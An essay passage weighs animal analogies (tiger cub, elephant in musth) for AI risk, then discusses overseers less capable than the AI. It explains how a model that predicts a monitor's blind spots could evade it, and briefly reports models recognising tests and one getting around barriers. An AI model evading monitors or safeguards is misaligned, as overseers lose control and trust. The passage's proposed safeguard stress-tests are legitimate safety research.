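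Some critics would rather drop most of these comparisons. They object that people offer analogies as illustrations but listeners take them as arguments, so a vivid animal example makes it seem that there is a detailed theory of AI when there isn't. People also tend to pick the animal that suits their conclusion. Someone who compares raising an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may maul its owner as an adult, could just as easily have chosen a golden retriever. We can't tell which one AI will resemble if all we know is that both animals can be trained.

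This is a fair criticism of the tiger cub as a prediction, since the prediction depends on the row of the table that nobody can fill in. It does less damage to an argument whose causes we can state directly. Yudkowsky and Soares can still say, without the example of prehistoric humans, that two goals may produce identical behavior in training. Hinton still needs to explain how to make a machine care, even if he drops the comparison to a mother.

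The critics prefer to argue from how AI systems work and how companies use them. That is better where the evidence exists, but the argument is often about systems that don't exist yet. Someone who expects future AI to be helpful because today's assistants mostly are is also relying on a comparison, between present models and later ones. These are more alike than a tiger and an AI, but the comparison can fail in the same way. If Anyone Builds It warns against confidence in either direction, since a new kind of AI might have little in common with current language models.

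A comparison can suggest what to look for even if it proves nothing. The comparison with musth, for instance, suggests giving a model the same request after different earlier conversations, an experiment worth doing whatever the result. But people may go on looking for what the comparison led them to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 19th-century physicists who thought that atoms gave off light much as tuning forks give off sound. They searched the spectrum for patterns like those of musical tones, but quantum theory later provided a quite different explanation. People who looked for a winter slowdown in ChatGPT may have made a similar, smaller mistake by expecting it to share human seasonal patterns.

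### When the trained mind is more capable than its trainer

Bull elephants are far stronger than their keepers, but the keepers plan better. They build gates, keep records and move the bull before he becomes dangerous. The bull doesn't plan around them. Nothing in the accounts from Assam or Oregon suggests that a bull in musth hides the fluid on his face or acts calm for a week so that someone will unlock the gate.

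Keepers manage dangerous animals largely because they can out-think them. People would lose that advantage over an AI that planned better than they did, which undermines the argument that they can manage dangerous AI because they have long managed dangerous animals. The same difference strengthens the warning that a trained creature can turn on its keeper.

Planning would also make past safety records less reliable. Suppose an enclosure has ten gates and one has a faulty latch. A bull that pushes one gate at random has a 10% chance of getting out, but an animal that could inspect the latches would go straight to the faulty one. Similarly, a monitor that catches 94% of bad actions stops most of them when the AI isn't trying to avoid it. If the AI could predict which actions the monitor misses, the monitor might stop almost none. A failure rate measured on models that weren't trying to avoid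 the monitor would therefore be a poor guide to a model that was.

Current models show parts of this behavior. Some recognize tests, and OpenAI's long-running model got around barriers, though it told its user about at least one of them. A model that keeps trying to get past a barrier is a problem even if it hides nothing, but people can still respond if they learn what happened.

An AI may also surpass its overseers at some tasks before others. It might be better than they are at finding security flaws in software but worse at judging whom it could persuade to keep quiet. The people in charge of its network access would then lose their advantage before the people in charge of its dealings with customers. "More capable than its trainer" is therefore too vague for planning, and a developer would want to know which safeguards depend on people being better than the AI at a particular skill.

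Minai writes that if AI becomes much more intelligent than we are, we may be no more able to constrain its attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours. It might or might not turn out to be benevolent. The comparison describes the gap in intelligence well, but developers can shape AI in a way that chimpanzees, who didn't design us, could not shape humans. This advantage is greatest before AI becomes more capable than we are, which is also when Hinton's tiger owner should act.

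Developers can already test safeguards with a small gap in ability between overseer and AI. They could put a weaker model, or people without specialist knowledge, in charge of a stronger model, tell the stronger model exactly which safeguards are in place, and instruct it to get past them in a sealed environment. Repeating this with overseers of different abilities would show how quickly each safeguard fails as the gap grows. A safeguard that worked only while the overseer was the better planner would be a poor choice for a system that might soon overtake its overseers.
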